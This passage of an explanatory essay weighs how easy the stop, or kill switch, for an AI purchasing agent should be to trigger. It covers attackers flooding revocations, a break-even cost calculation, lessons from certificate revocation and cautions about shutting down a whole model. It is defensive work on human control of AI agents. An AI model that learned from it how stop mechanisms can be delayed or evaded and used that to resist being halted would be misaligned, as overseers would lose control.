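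An attacker can also exploit such a limit. A malicious customer could create ten worthless delegations every minute and revoke them with valid signatures, which would use up the allowance and delay the real stop. The provider can ignore repeat revocations of a root that has already ended and charge for creating huge numbers of delegations. It should accept the first valid revocation of any root immediately.

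### Whether an easy stop is worth the risk

People who favour easy stops argue that a company can repair a false stop but may not be able to repair a missed one. With the purchasing agent's figures, a false stop costs $20,000 and a missed stop $1 million. If a warning arrives and the company must decide at once, stopping is the better choice whenever the chance that the warning is genuine exceeds:

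20,000 ÷ (20,000 + 1,000,000), or about 2%

The other side replies that attackers will notice how easy the stop is to trigger. The formula treats a warning's reliability as fixed, but a rival who can trigger a stop for free may do so every week. Without a stop, the company would expect to lose $100,000 a year, assuming one $1 million emergency every ten years. Five false stops a year, at $20,000 each, would cost the same. If strangers triggered more than five a year, the stop would be worse than having none, even if it worked perfectly in every real emergency.

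Certificate issuers have long argued over how much proof a revocation request should require. In the Trustico discussion, Ryan Sleevi warned that accepting weak proof of control could let anyone sharing an internet address with a website revoke its certificate. But he also described a case where a rigid proof requirement would have blocked a legitimate revocation. After an apparent break-in at the registry for Togo's web addresses, somebody obtained a certificate for google.tg from Let's Encrypt. Google did not have the private key, and its servers didn't support the issuer's usual tests of control. Let's Encrypt revoked the certificate after examining other evidence and consulting third parties.

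Deadlines raise the same conflict. The industry's rules require issuers to revoke certificates within 24 hours or five days, depending on the problem. Sectigo's podcast *Root Causes 431* quotes a message in which Mozilla calls longer delays undesirable but accepts that some are necessary in exceptional cases. Mozilla wanted to phase out those exceptions. Wilson (2024), in *MRSP 3.0*, sought comments on a proposal that issuers test their mass-revocation plans every year, in part by revoking 30 randomly chosen certificates within five days.

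Such drills make a false stop cheaper because people get better at replacing what they lose. If the purchasing company cut its restoration time from 3 hours 10 minutes to 30 minutes, and the cost fell in proportion, each false stop would cost about $3,200. The company could then tolerate 31 false stops a year before having a kill switch became worse than not having one. Faster recovery also weakens an extortionist's threat to trigger a stop.

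An easy stop is the right choice for an agent whose work can wait, provided that the stop only pauses it, staff can restore it quickly and an attacker can't keep triggering it. The purchasing agent meets those conditions if the company adopts the pause and separate roots. The case for making a stop harder to trigger is stronger when halting the agent endangers people, switches off a safeguard or affects many customers at once. A hospital might require two people to completely stop its agent for urgent supplies, but still let one person block unusual orders.

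Stops aimed at a whole model deserve the most caution, because a false order to shut down a widely used model could halt thousands of companies' agents at once, including agents with nothing wrong with them. McEachran warns that a shutdown could disrupt organisations around the world, and lists two more US bills that followed the AI Kill Switch Act in September 2026, the Stop Rogue AI Act and the AI Emergency Button Act.
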